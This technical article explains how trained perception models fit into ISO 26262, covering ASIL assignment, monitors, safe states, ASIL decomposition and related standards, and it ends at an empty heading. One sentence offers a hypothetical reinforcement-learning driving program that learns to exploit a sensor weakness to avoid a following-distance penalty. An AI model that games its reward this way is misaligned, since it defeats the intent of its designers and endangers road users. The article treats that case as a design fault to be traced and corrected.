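# Fitting machine-learning components into ISO 26262: safety monitors, safe states and ASIL decomposition

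## What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Carmakers and their suppliers follow it to prevent injuries caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as airbag controllers and steering software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has twelve parts, including ones on vocabulary, hardware and software development, and motorcycles. ISO is preparing a third edition, and on 14 October 2026 it opened twelve-week ballots on the drafts of Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes.

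ISO 26262 is not a law in the United States or the European Union, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains how it can affect a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer in the EU is liable for damage from a defective product even without fault. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the manufacturer can prove that nobody could have avoided or noticed the defect given the state of technology at delivery. For functional safety, ISO 26262 counts as a more or less complete record of that state of technology.

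The ISO 26262 committee had in mind circuits and code that people write line by line, but developers now train much of the software that helps steer and brake cars on examples. Engineers who want to use trained software in a function whose failure could kill someone must still fit it into the standard's concepts. They can add a second element next to the trained one or a monitor above it, keep the two separate on a shared computer, and give the vehicle a safe state to enter when the trained element stops working. All of these methods start from a safety requirement with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), so this section first explains how ASILs are assigned.

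### From a hazard to a letter

Engineers first write an item definition, which describes what the function does at the level of the whole vehicle, where its limits lie and what it interacts with. It does not yet cover sensors or code. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment that follows, analysts list the ways the function could malfunction, consider each malfunction in the driving situations where it might occur, and note every combination that could hurt someone. They call each of these combinations a hazardous event and rate it on three scales.

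*Severity* is the expected harm, from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate) and S2 (severe, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or fatal). *Exposure* is how commonly the vehicle is in the situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). This rating does not depend on how often the malfunction occurs. *Controllability* is the chance that the people involved, including the driver and other road users, can avert the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

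The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (the least stringent) to D (the most). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA, reproduced the table from the 2011 edition in a 2018 study of automated lane centering, and Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, print the same one:

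| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality processes suffice, and it is not an ASIL. Schildbach points out that adding the three digits reproduces the whole table: ten gives D, nine C, eight B and seven A. Any lower sum gives QM, as does a zero on any scale. One step on any scale therefore changes the ASIL by one letter. A probably fatal crash in a very rare situation (S3, E1, C3) gets an A, as does a light injury in an everyday one (S1, E4, C2). Abbaspour and colleagues place unintended airbag deployment at D, some kinds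 of unintended braking at C, failed brake lights at B and the loss of both rear lights at A.

Controllability is the rating that automation changes. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving in some circumstances, and the driver may look away but must take over on notice. NHTSA's analysts rated a lane-centering system at each level from 1 to 5. When the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, they rated the hazard ASIL B with an engaged driver, but ASIL D from Level 3 upwards and for a Level 2 system that lets the driver's attention wander. The rating rises, although the lane-centering function is the same, because the driver may no longer be watching to catch the error. They rated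 steering too much ASIL D in every case. The analysts found no clear guidance in the standard on how to rate controllability for automated vehicles, and for Levels 4 and 5 they used the most conservative class, C3.

### From a safety goal to a component

Every hazardous event with an ASIL gets at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle function, which inherits the event's ASIL. Engineers then develop more detailed requirements in stages, which Part 10, the standard's guidelines, illustrates with an airbag. The hazard is unintended deployment, and the safety goal is that the airbag deploys only in a crash that calls for it. The functional safety concept, which describes what the system must do to meet the goal, might add a redundant function to detect a collision. The technical safety concept then specifies two independent accelerometers with different orientations and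 two independent firing circuits, with deployment only if both circuits close. Engineers then write separate requirements for the hardware and the software.

Each safety requirement inherits the ASIL of its parent. A requirement with several parents takes the highest of their ASILs, and a software component that implements several requirements takes the highest of theirs. The only way to lower the ASIL of a derived requirement is ASIL decomposition, which replaces a requirement with redundant ones on independent elements. The number of requirements also grows quickly. Before any circuit design, NHTSA's analysts had gone from five safety goals for lane centering to 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

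An *element* is any part of a system to which engineers can attach a requirement, whether a subsystem, a component, a piece of hardware or a unit of software. A *safety mechanism* is a technical measure, such as a redundant sensor or a supervising program, that detects a fault, tolerates it or brings the vehicle into a safe state. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the time from a fault to the hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts, so the mechanism must act within this time.

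In a *cascading failure*, one element's failure causes another to fail, as when a runaway program overwrites its neighbour's memory. In a *common-cause failure*, two or more elements fail because of a single event or root cause. ISO illustrates a variant of common-cause failure with a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors. The system treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and enters a safe state. If both sensors err in the same direction and their readings differ by less than 5 °C, the system does not detect the fault.

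### Random failures have a number, systematic ones do not

A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value somewhere in the system, and the error can lead to a failure, in which an element no longer does its job. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) follows the standard in defining *random hardware failures* as failures that occur unpredictably during a part's life but follow a probability distribution. For example, a gate may stick at one value or return a wrong result in a single cycle. The rate of such failures can be measured over many thousands of parts.

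Engineers measure that rate in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure in 10^9 hours. For violations of a safety goal through random hardware failure, Schildbach gives targets of 10 FIT (10^-8 per hour) at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL C and B. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, they total 4 × 10^8 hours, and the ASIL D target allows about four such failures a year among them. The hardware components share this allowance. In Schildbach's example, the supplier of a control unit declares 3 FIT for it, which leaves 7 FIT for the rest of the chain.

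*Systematic failures* come from faults in a specification or a design. Some hardware faults are of this kind, and so are all software faults, because software does not wear out. If a program contains a bug, every copy in every car will fail whenever the triggering conditions occur. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring in-vehicle networks, notes that such failures are hard to quantify with probabilistic methods. ISO 26262 requires rigorous development work instead of a numerical estimate of their likelihood.

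The required rigour is easiest to see in Part 6, which covers software. Its tables list development methods and grade each for each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation either way. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) uses error handling in the software architecture as an example. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which the software gives up some performance but keeps its essential functions. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. A team may use a method not listed in the tables if it can give a rationale that the method reaches the same goal, but Schildbach reports wide agreement that testing the finished product cannot replace a sound process.

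An ASIL mainly concerns systematic safety, and the probabilistic targets that come with it apply to random hardware failures, not to software. Part 10 of ISO 26262 contrasts this with IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends, which states its integrity levels in probabilistic terms. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the integrity levels of several industries by failures per hour, with automotive D at 10^-8, C and B at 10^-7 and A at 10^-6. The figures for D, C and B are the hardware targets. The standard does not allow an ASIL D program to fail once in 10^8 hours, nor does it let a team reach ASIL D by measuring such a rate on a new program.

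A partial exception is that a component with a long record on the road may qualify as *proven in use*, in which case its observed incident rate does count. According to Schildbach, that rate must be below 1 FIT for ASIL D. The component must also be identical, or very nearly so, to the one used on the road, which rules out anything newly developed.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accepts that existing standards set no probabilistic target for software, but argues that trained software should have one. Standards do set targets for a safety function as a whole, and systematic faults contribute to the function's actual failure rate, so an analyst could work backwards through a fault tree to a permissible rate for the trained component. The argument is sound in principle and suits a component whose errors people already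 measure in percentages, but the rate would be so low that it is hard to demonstrate. To show a rate below 10^-8 per hour with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone, a team would need about 300 million hours without a failure, and strictly speaking it could not change the system during that time. Schildbach rules out brute-force testing of automated vehicles for the same reasons.

### A trained model and a motorway

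A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train a model to recognise lorries, developers collect images in which people have marked the lorries, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the function's output matches the marks as closely as possible. Nobody writes rules for recognising a lorry. A software component whose behaviour comes from such training is a *learned component*. In cars, learned components are most often used for perception. A convolutional neural network applies filters to the camera image, and training has made these filters respond to edges, textures and simple shapes. The perception software combines these features to recognise vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. Other software tracks the objects, plans a path and commands the brakes and steering.

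An illustrative example is a hypothetical Level 3 motorway system in which a camera network detects obstacles. It resembles the generic "highway chauffeur" for divided highways with restricted access that Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed for NHTSA in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. The driver is the first fallback but needs 10 to 15 seconds to take over, according to an estimate they cite. At 120 km/h, the car travels more than 330 metres in ten seconds.

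The system has two safety goals.

**Goal 1: brake for an obstacle in the lane.** A collision at motorway speed can kill, so severity is S3. Slower or stopped vehicles ahead are part of ordinary motorway traffic, so exposure is E4. The driver is not watching and cannot take over in time, so controllability is C3. These ratings sum to ten, which makes the goal ASIL D. The exposure rating depends on how the analyst defines the situation. If "obstacle" meant only debris on an empty road, E2 might be defensible, and the goal would drop to ASIL B. The industry has no standard way of choosing operational situations, as Becker and colleagues note, so every ASIL depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

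**Goal 2** is to avoid braking hard without cause. A falsely detected obstacle can make the car stop suddenly in front of a heavy lorry. Severity is again S3, and exposure is again E4 because this is ordinary motorway driving. But here the drivers behind are awake and looking ahead, and most of them can brake or steer around the car, so controllability is C2. The three ratings add up to nine, which makes the goal ASIL C.

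The camera network has to meet requirements from both safety goals. Requirements to report real obstacles inherit ASIL D, and requirements not to report nonexistent ones inherit ASIL C. Because a single component implements both, the whole network is assigned ASIL D. The two goals also conflict. A network of this kind typically gives each detection a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the car reacts. Lowering the threshold catches more real obstacles but also produces more false detections, and raising it does the reverse, so neither braking nor carrying on is a safe default when the network is uncertain.

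A safety mechanism also has little time to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h when a stopped lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, just as a fault freezes the network's output. With full braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 70 metres to stop, so braking must begin within the first 80 metres. The car covers that distance in 2.4 seconds, after which no safety mechanism can prevent the collision by braking.

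ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a frozen output. But the network might also report an empty lane when a lorry is in it, even though the camera, computer and code are all working as designed. ISO 26262 does not address the nominal performance of a system. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of performance or specification that endanger people although nothing is broken. For the learned component itself, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), provides a framework for AI in road vehicles, from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence behind a safety argument.

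## Where a learned model departs from the standard's assumptions

The software methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 rely on three conditions. Engineers specify what the code must do before anyone writes it, any departure from that specification is someone's mistake, and a colleague can look for the mistake in units small enough to read. Ordinary code usually meets these conditions, but a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images meets them only in part.

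### No one can fully specify a pedestrian

Software development under ISO 26262 follows the V model. On the left side of the V, engineers refine the safety requirements into software requirements, an architecture and unit designs, and check each level against the one above. On the right side, they test the units and then the assembled software against the matching levels on the left. An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard it guards against. This works only if the requirements on each component are complete. Spanfelner and colleagues made this point about driver assistance in 2012, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* applies it to machine learning.

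An engineer can specify which accelerometer readings should fire an airbag, but there is no comparable specification of what counts as a pedestrian. A definition such as "upright, on two legs and moving" leaves out wheelchair users and a child crouching at the kerb. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only partially. This is a large part of why engineers use a learned component, so writing requirements more diligently would not supply the missing specification.

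The training images cannot replace a specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that a specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly an infinite number, while a training set covers only its own examples. Those examples may not represent real traffic, they include few dangerous situations, and traffic changes after training ends. Training also does not verify the network, because it fits the network to the training images, so good agreement with them is expected.

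Part of the V model still applies to a learned component. The requirement "detect pedestrians whom the car might hit" is abstract but complete, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also specify the data, for instance how many images must show people at night or half hidden by parked cars, and check the collected images against that specification. But a data set that meets its specification does not guarantee a network that detects pedestrians. Partial specifications of what counts as a pedestrian help a little. In an example from *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, so software can discard any taller detection. This check helps prevent unnecessary braking, but it cannot help when the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no detection to measure.

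### A miss without a fault

In ISO 26262, a failure starts with a fault, and much of what can go wrong with a neural network fits this model. Engineers treat a flipped memory cell holding one of the network's parameters like any other random hardware fault. Mislabelled images, an unsuitable arrangement of layers or a bug in the training program are systematic faults. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* classes several of these as specific to machine learning but finds that they cause the same kind of failure as faulty code, a wrong output for some input.

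In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A driving program penalised for following too closely might learn to exploit a sensor weakness that hides the distance. This behaviour is surprising, but an analyst can also trace it to a fault, the badly designed penalty.

The account does not cover errors that the network makes even when everyone has done their job. Developers measure a network's error rate before release and do not expect it to be zero. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand in the test images, nothing has broken, and no engineer can point to a faulty line of code. The miss is a functional insufficiency and falls under ISO 21448. Such insufficiencies become dangerous under what that standard calls triggering conditions, which could include low sun behind a person in dark clothes.

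It is not always obvious whether ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 applies, because the same failure can fall under either, depending on its cause. For example, a detector might often miss wheelchair users. If the data specification called for images of them and the team forgot to collect any, that is a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 applies. If nobody thought of wheelchairs, the specification was insufficient, and ISO 21448 applies. ISO 21448 also applies if the team had plenty of such images and the network still performs poorly. The danger to the wheelchair user is the same in each case, but the engineers' task differs. They can remove a fault and check that it is gone, but they can often only reduce an insufficiency and must then justify the remaining risk.

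Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for that justification, including that the new system should be at least as safe overall as what it replaces and that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers turn the chosen principle into measurable targets for classes of driving scenario and test against them.

Harm can also occur when the system works exactly as intended, because a driver may overestimate the assistance and stop watching the road. The standard's definition of a hazard requires malfunctioning behaviour, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended widening it to include such interactions between driver and system. ISO 21448 has since covered some of them under foreseeable misuse.

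### Units that change with every training run

ISO 26262 describes software as a hierarchy of components, with units at the lowest level. Part 6 limits the size of components and calls for each to have a coherent purpose, so that a reviewer can understand each component and compare it with its requirements.

A neural network's layers and connections have no useful function until training gives them one. A researcher might find some values inside a pedestrian detector that respond to legs and call them a leg-detecting unit, but that unit may no longer exist after the network is retrained on slightly different images. Even retraining on the same images can produce different parameters, because the procedure settles on one of many possible solutions. An assessment of the network's inner parts would therefore be hard to reuse after an update.

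The assumption still holds reasonably well one level up. Engineers can treat the motorway system's obstacle network as one unit, with a defined input and output, and test it separately from the programmed software around it. But they cannot read it, and it is hard to say whether such a unit is small or coherent enough for Part 6. Separating functions is also a problem when several of them share layers.

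In end-to-end learning, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, as in an experiment that Bojarski and colleagues published in 2016, so there is no separate lane detector or path planner to which an engineer could attach a requirement. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* advises that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning and should limit machine learning to individual components. It also notes that an end-to-end network in some cases needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

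### How many of the methods survive

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* also counts 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, 34 of them at the unit level, and assesses whether each of those 34 could be used on a learned component. Techniques that look only at inputs and outputs, such as testing at boundary values, carry over unchanged. So does fault injection, in which testers break links in the network or alter its parameters. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the implementation step by step, would need adapting because nobody can read a network that way.

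About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques do not apply to a trained model at all. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose. The remaining techniques help less than their number suggests, because most of the highly recommended ones that carry over unchanged belong to the lower ASILs.

The proposed remedy was to define techniques by their intent. For example, the rule on variable names is meant to make code clearer, so the standard could call for accepted ways of increasing clarity and let the team choose. This would extend Part 6's existing permission for justified substitutes. The difficulty is agreeing on which methods to accept for a network.

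Counting techniques is a crude measure, since losing a naming rule matters less than losing code review. Salay and Czarnecki, two of the three researchers, went further in 2018 and asked which property of a trained model causes the loss. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one, worked out the weighted share that a team could still use, and averaged it over the four ASILs:

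| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian network normally has no specification, and people cannot read the model. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but the share of usable methods cannot exceed the lower figure in each column. That leaves at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. The missing specification severely limits testing because testers need to know the right answer, while being unable to read the model hardly affects it. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that Part 6's reasoning, that enough rigour in development makes the remaining risk acceptable, works for trained software only if developers address both obstacles.

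Since then, most changes have come in companion documents. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024, so its software methods remain current. ISO 21448 (2022) includes a section on the implications of machine learning, and *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the standard among a group of new documents on AI. The most relevant of the others here are ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, and ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles.

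### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies in the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Its scope is slightly wider than that of ISO 21448, which concerns functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, but ISO 21448 does not.

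Engineers also have to decide which standard covers each part of the vehicle. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, distinguish an AI model, the trained part such as a network with its parameters, from an AI system, the larger element that contains one or more models along with the processing before and after them. They place the AI system as a whole and its models under ISO/PAS 8800. The full item, all non-AI elements and any processing that is not itself an AI model stay under ISO 26262.

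For the motorway example, that gives the following division:

| Part of the motorway system | Main document |
|---|---|
| The complete motorway function | ISO 26262 |
| Programmed code that resizes the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| The trained obstacle detector | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Programmed code that merges duplicate detections | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system made up of the detector and this code | ISO/PAS 8800 |
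| The brake controller | ISO 26262 |

ISO 21448 applies as well, because the function depends on a camera.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The ASIL still comes from ISO 26262, and the AI system still receives its safety requirements from the level above. However, the team may have to send those requirements back for revision because it cannot find suitable data, the network does not generalise to new conditions, or the evidence is too weak. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle function can then restrict the conditions in which it operates, or add another type of sensor, so that the AI system has less to achieve. If the obstacle detector performs badly at night, for example, they might allow the motorway function only by day.

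Annex C contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, about seven pages long. In a draft that ISO circulated in August 2024, the analysis had one section on Part 4, which covers system-level development, and another on Part 6. Annex F, about three pages long, covers how to identify software units in systems that use neural networks. A team that treats the whole network as one unit can test it against a requirement to detect obstacles but cannot examine its internal workings. Treating each layer as a unit gives the team smaller pieces, but someone must then specify what each layer should do. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but impose no requirements.

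ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI on two scales. The *usage level* depends on the AI system's task. ISO relates levels A1, A2 and C to the uses that ISO/PAS 8800 covers, in which AI provides a function with safety requirements or acts as a safety mechanism. The *technology class* depends on how complex the problem is and how far existing standards can still demonstrate adequate safety. Class I is the easiest case, in which an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is enough. A short decision tree that an engineer can read might qualify for Class I, but a neural network that detects pedestrians would not.

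ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these levels and classes in its own text. Its guidance applies when engineers have allocated a safety requirement to the AI technology. The usage levels may still help engineers work out what those requirements are.

### A battery gauge as a worked case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tried this division on a much simpler system than a camera. An electric car needs to estimate how much charge its battery holds, partly to avoid overcharging the cells. Overcharging can cause excessive heat and, in extreme cases, thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat drives further heating. Conventional software estimates the charge from the current flowing in and out and the battery's voltage at rest. In the study, a neural network estimates it from voltage, current and temperature. Because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras or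 radar, the researchers consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient and do not apply ISO 21448.

A monitor, a simple program without AI, reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. Engineers can develop the monitor entirely under ISO 26262, so it forms a natural boundary between the two documents. The monitor relieves the network of safety requirements only if it can intervene for every way the network can fail. Otherwise the network keeps some of those requirements.

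The researchers took the typical sensor failures from Part 5 of ISO 26262, which include readings that are out of range, offset, stuck at a plausible value or oscillating. They assigned several of the measures against these failures to the network and the rest to the monitor. They paid most attention to estimates that are too low, since a charger might then put too much energy into the battery. They link this error to the most severe hazard, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

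The researchers tested how bad readings affect the network's estimates, using an existing trained model that makes each estimate from 300 successive steps of data. The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number. They fixed one bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the resulting estimates with those from undisturbed data. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 bit positions, separately for voltage, current and temperature.

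Errors in the voltage disturbed the estimates most and errors in the temperature least, even though the temperature data changed most when bits were stuck at 0. An engineer who judged the danger by the size of the error in the readings would have got the order wrong, because the network gives its inputs different weights.

The timing of a fault's effect can also make it hard to detect in testing. Fixing the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 had no marked effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault. The readings are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 before they reach the network, and the eleventh bit is already 1 in the upper half of that range.

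The experiment supports checking the inputs, but it provides little evidence about the learned component's own limits. A stuck bit is a kind of fault that ISO 26262 has always covered. The researchers did not study the network's errors when its readings are correct, used only discharge data, and left evaluating the monitor to future work.

### What "developed to ASIL B" means for a trained model

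Suppose a supplier offers a pedestrian detector "developed to ASIL B". If the detector were ordinary code, the customer could use the ASIL B column in the tables of Part 6 to ask for evidence that the supplier had used each highly recommended method or a justified substitute. Trained models have no agreed equivalent of that column, and a common-sense complaint is that no document explains what the label means for them.

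The complaint is largely right. In its introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO accepts that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document concentrates instead on how to build an assurance argument for each project, which is a documented case, with evidence, that the AI elements are safe enough. This leaves gaps, as in the battery study, where Skoglund and colleagues list seven kinds of test for AI systems, including statistical testing and tests with noise added to the input, but do not grade them by ASIL.

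An ASIL still has some meaning for a trained model. The safety requirement and the requirements on the surrounding code keep their ASILs. The hardware that runs the network must still meet the targets for random failures, and some of the methods in Part 6 still work. But there is no agreement on how much more data, testing or accuracy ASIL D demands than ASIL B. Two suppliers could use the same ASIL label in good faith after doing quite different amounts of work, so the customer has to read the argument behind it.

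### A QM rating does not make a model harmless

Teams may leave a component out of the safety analysis because it has no ASIL and is rated only QM (quality management). Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI components. Their example received its QM rating directly from the hazard analysis, but a QM rating can also result from splitting a requirement between two elements.

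One example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. Perception software, which often uses neural networks, checks whether the car is on such a road. If an ordinary road runs close to a motorway, the software could wrongly place the car on the motorway and offer hands-off driving. If the driver accepts, the car could then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something.

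The researchers rated this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. The digits add up to six, which gives QM. The researchers specified no safe state and noted that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is allowed. Under ISO 21448, they also rated the event S2 and C2. That rating does not include exposure. An event with both severity and controllability above zero requires a closer look at the remaining risk, so this one still needed a safety assessment even though it needed no ASIL.

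The QM rating may have been too generous. The event would have been ASIL A if the analysts had rated exposure E3 or controllability C3. There is a case for C3, since the researchers say that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. But the argument does not depend on this rating, because an event rated S1 and C1 gets QM at every level of exposure, and ISO 21448 would still call for an assessment.

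In the example requirements, the perception software must produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with a driver alert and controlled deceleration. The software must also be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

Those last two figures are far apart. At five classifications a second, a model makes 180,000 in ten hours, and at 99 per cent accuracy 1,800 of them would be wrong. An accuracy that looks good in a test report can therefore mean far too many errors on the road. The researchers offer the numbers as a proof of concept, and for the example they assumed, rather than measured, that the remaining risk was too high.

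### Where the third edition stands

A third edition of ISO 26262 might fill some of these gaps, but its parts are at different stages of revision. ISO is balloting drafts of Parts 5, 8 and 10 until early January 2027. Part 6, where methods for learned software would most naturally go, appears to be further behind. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the Part 6 revision to 21 October 2024 and still listed it as a working draft in June 2026. ISO closed comments on a working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, on 3 March 2026.

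Estimates of the publication date vary. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as likely. *Automotive Standards Update*, by the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028. Omnex's timetable needs some caution, because it placed the formal draft stage in late 2027 and three parts had already reached that stage by October 2026. Omnex also reports that Part 6 had drawn about 300 comments, more than any other part, which suggests that the work is concentrated there.

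UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) is the best available account of what the third edition will contain on machine learning, though it is an early one. UL Solutions, a certification company, expected the edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration, add guidelines for handling training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800. The committee may have changed its plans since, and ISO has now marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. In 2026, Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps for the committees to address.

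ISO 26262 will probably continue to exclude the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, since the scope that ISO gives for the new draft of Part 5 still does. If the new Part 6 has the same exclusion, it may offer better methods for preventing faults in a trained model, but ISO 21448 will still cover cases where a network with no fault misses a pedestrian.

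## ASIL decomposition between a learned model and a second element

In the motorway example, the obstacle network inherits ASIL D from Goal 1, and there is no agreed way to develop a trained model to ASIL D. A lower ASIL for the network would reduce this problem, and ISO 26262 allows it through ASIL decomposition, in which a second, independent element takes on the same requirement.

Clause 5 of Part 9 sets out the rules for ASIL decomposition. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a page from a safety-analysis tool's manual, reproduces the standard's definition, which begins "apportioning of safety requirements redundantly to sufficiently independent elements". Because the apportioning must be redundant, simply dividing a task between two elements does not qualify. If a camera detects a lorry and a computer calculates how hard to brake, the car hits the lorry when either one fails, so both keep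 ASIL D.

### The permitted splits

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

In a label such as B(D), the letter before the brackets is the ASIL to which engineers develop the element, and the letter inside is the ASIL of the safety goal behind the requirement. A camera channel with this label needs ASIL B development methods but serves an ASIL D goal.

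Engineers can split a requirement more than once. Documentation from No Magic, a maker of modelling software, lists B(D) + A(D) as a valid split of C(D), so an ASIL D requirement first split into C(D) + A(D) can end up on three elements at B(D), A(D) and A(D). The letter in brackets remains D after each split.

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two halves of every split add up to the original level. This "ASIL algebra" is easy to misuse. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the standard's development, warned that companies were applying the method in ways that did not fully match its intent. It suggested that this happened because carmakers need to divide a system into packages for their suppliers, and because designers like to work from the bottom up, combining parts that already have an ASIL in the hope of reaching a higher one. A team makes this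 bottom-up mistake if it buys two pedestrian detectors "developed to ASIL B" and adds them up to ASIL D.

Decomposition lowers the ASILs of the individual elements but leaves the overall safety requirement on the vehicle unchanged. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) inaccurately describes it as reducing the "overall system safety requirements" through redundancy and diversification.

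### The conditions attached to a split

The hardest condition for a learned component to meet is that each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself. In the airbag with two firing circuits, for example, either circuit can prevent an unwanted deployment by staying open, even if the other closes.

The two elements must also be sufficiently independent. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), if they are not, both redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL. If that was ASIL D, the team must develop two ASIL D elements instead of one. Two copies of one network running on separate computers are not sufficiently independent, because they share every mistake made in training.

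Decomposition does not lower the targets for random hardware failures. FS Micro's *Article #56*, a blog post by a functional-safety consultant, discusses a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement. The microcontroller needs only ordinary quality management against systematic failures, but it must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures under clause 5.4.5 of Part 9. In the motorway system, the limit for Goal 1 therefore stays at 10 FIT, and the hardware analysis must include the computer that runs the network even if the network is labelled QM(D).

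Engineers must also integrate the two elements and verify the result at the original ASIL. The same level applies to anything both elements depend on. For example, two obstacle-detection channels might share a small program that passes their braking requests to the brakes. If that program fails, neither channel can stop the car, so the program stays at ASIL D, as does the brake controller.

A team can split a requirement at any stage, from the functional safety concept down to hardware and software. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (Mohan, Törngren and Behere, 2017) recommends doing so as early as possible, preferably in the functional safety concept. A learned component gives the team another reason to start early, because the second element may need another sensor, which the team can hardly add after designing the car.

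### When the second element only checks the first

Part 9 has a separate clause, 5.4.7, for splits between a function and the safety mechanism that monitors it. The mechanism should take the higher of the two levels. For an ASIL D requirement with a QM function, the mechanism is assigned D(D) and the function QM(D). This is because a checking program is usually smaller and simpler than the program it checks, so developing it rigorously costs less.

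The clause also requires engineers to give the function its own safety requirement, at whatever level the split leaves for it. QM(D) therefore differs slightly from plain QM. A QM(D) component contributes to an ASIL D goal, whereas a component that gets QM directly from the hazard analysis does not support any ASIL-rated goal. The QM(D) component's low level is justified only while the other element is present, independent and able to do the job.

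### A QM model under an ASIL D monitor

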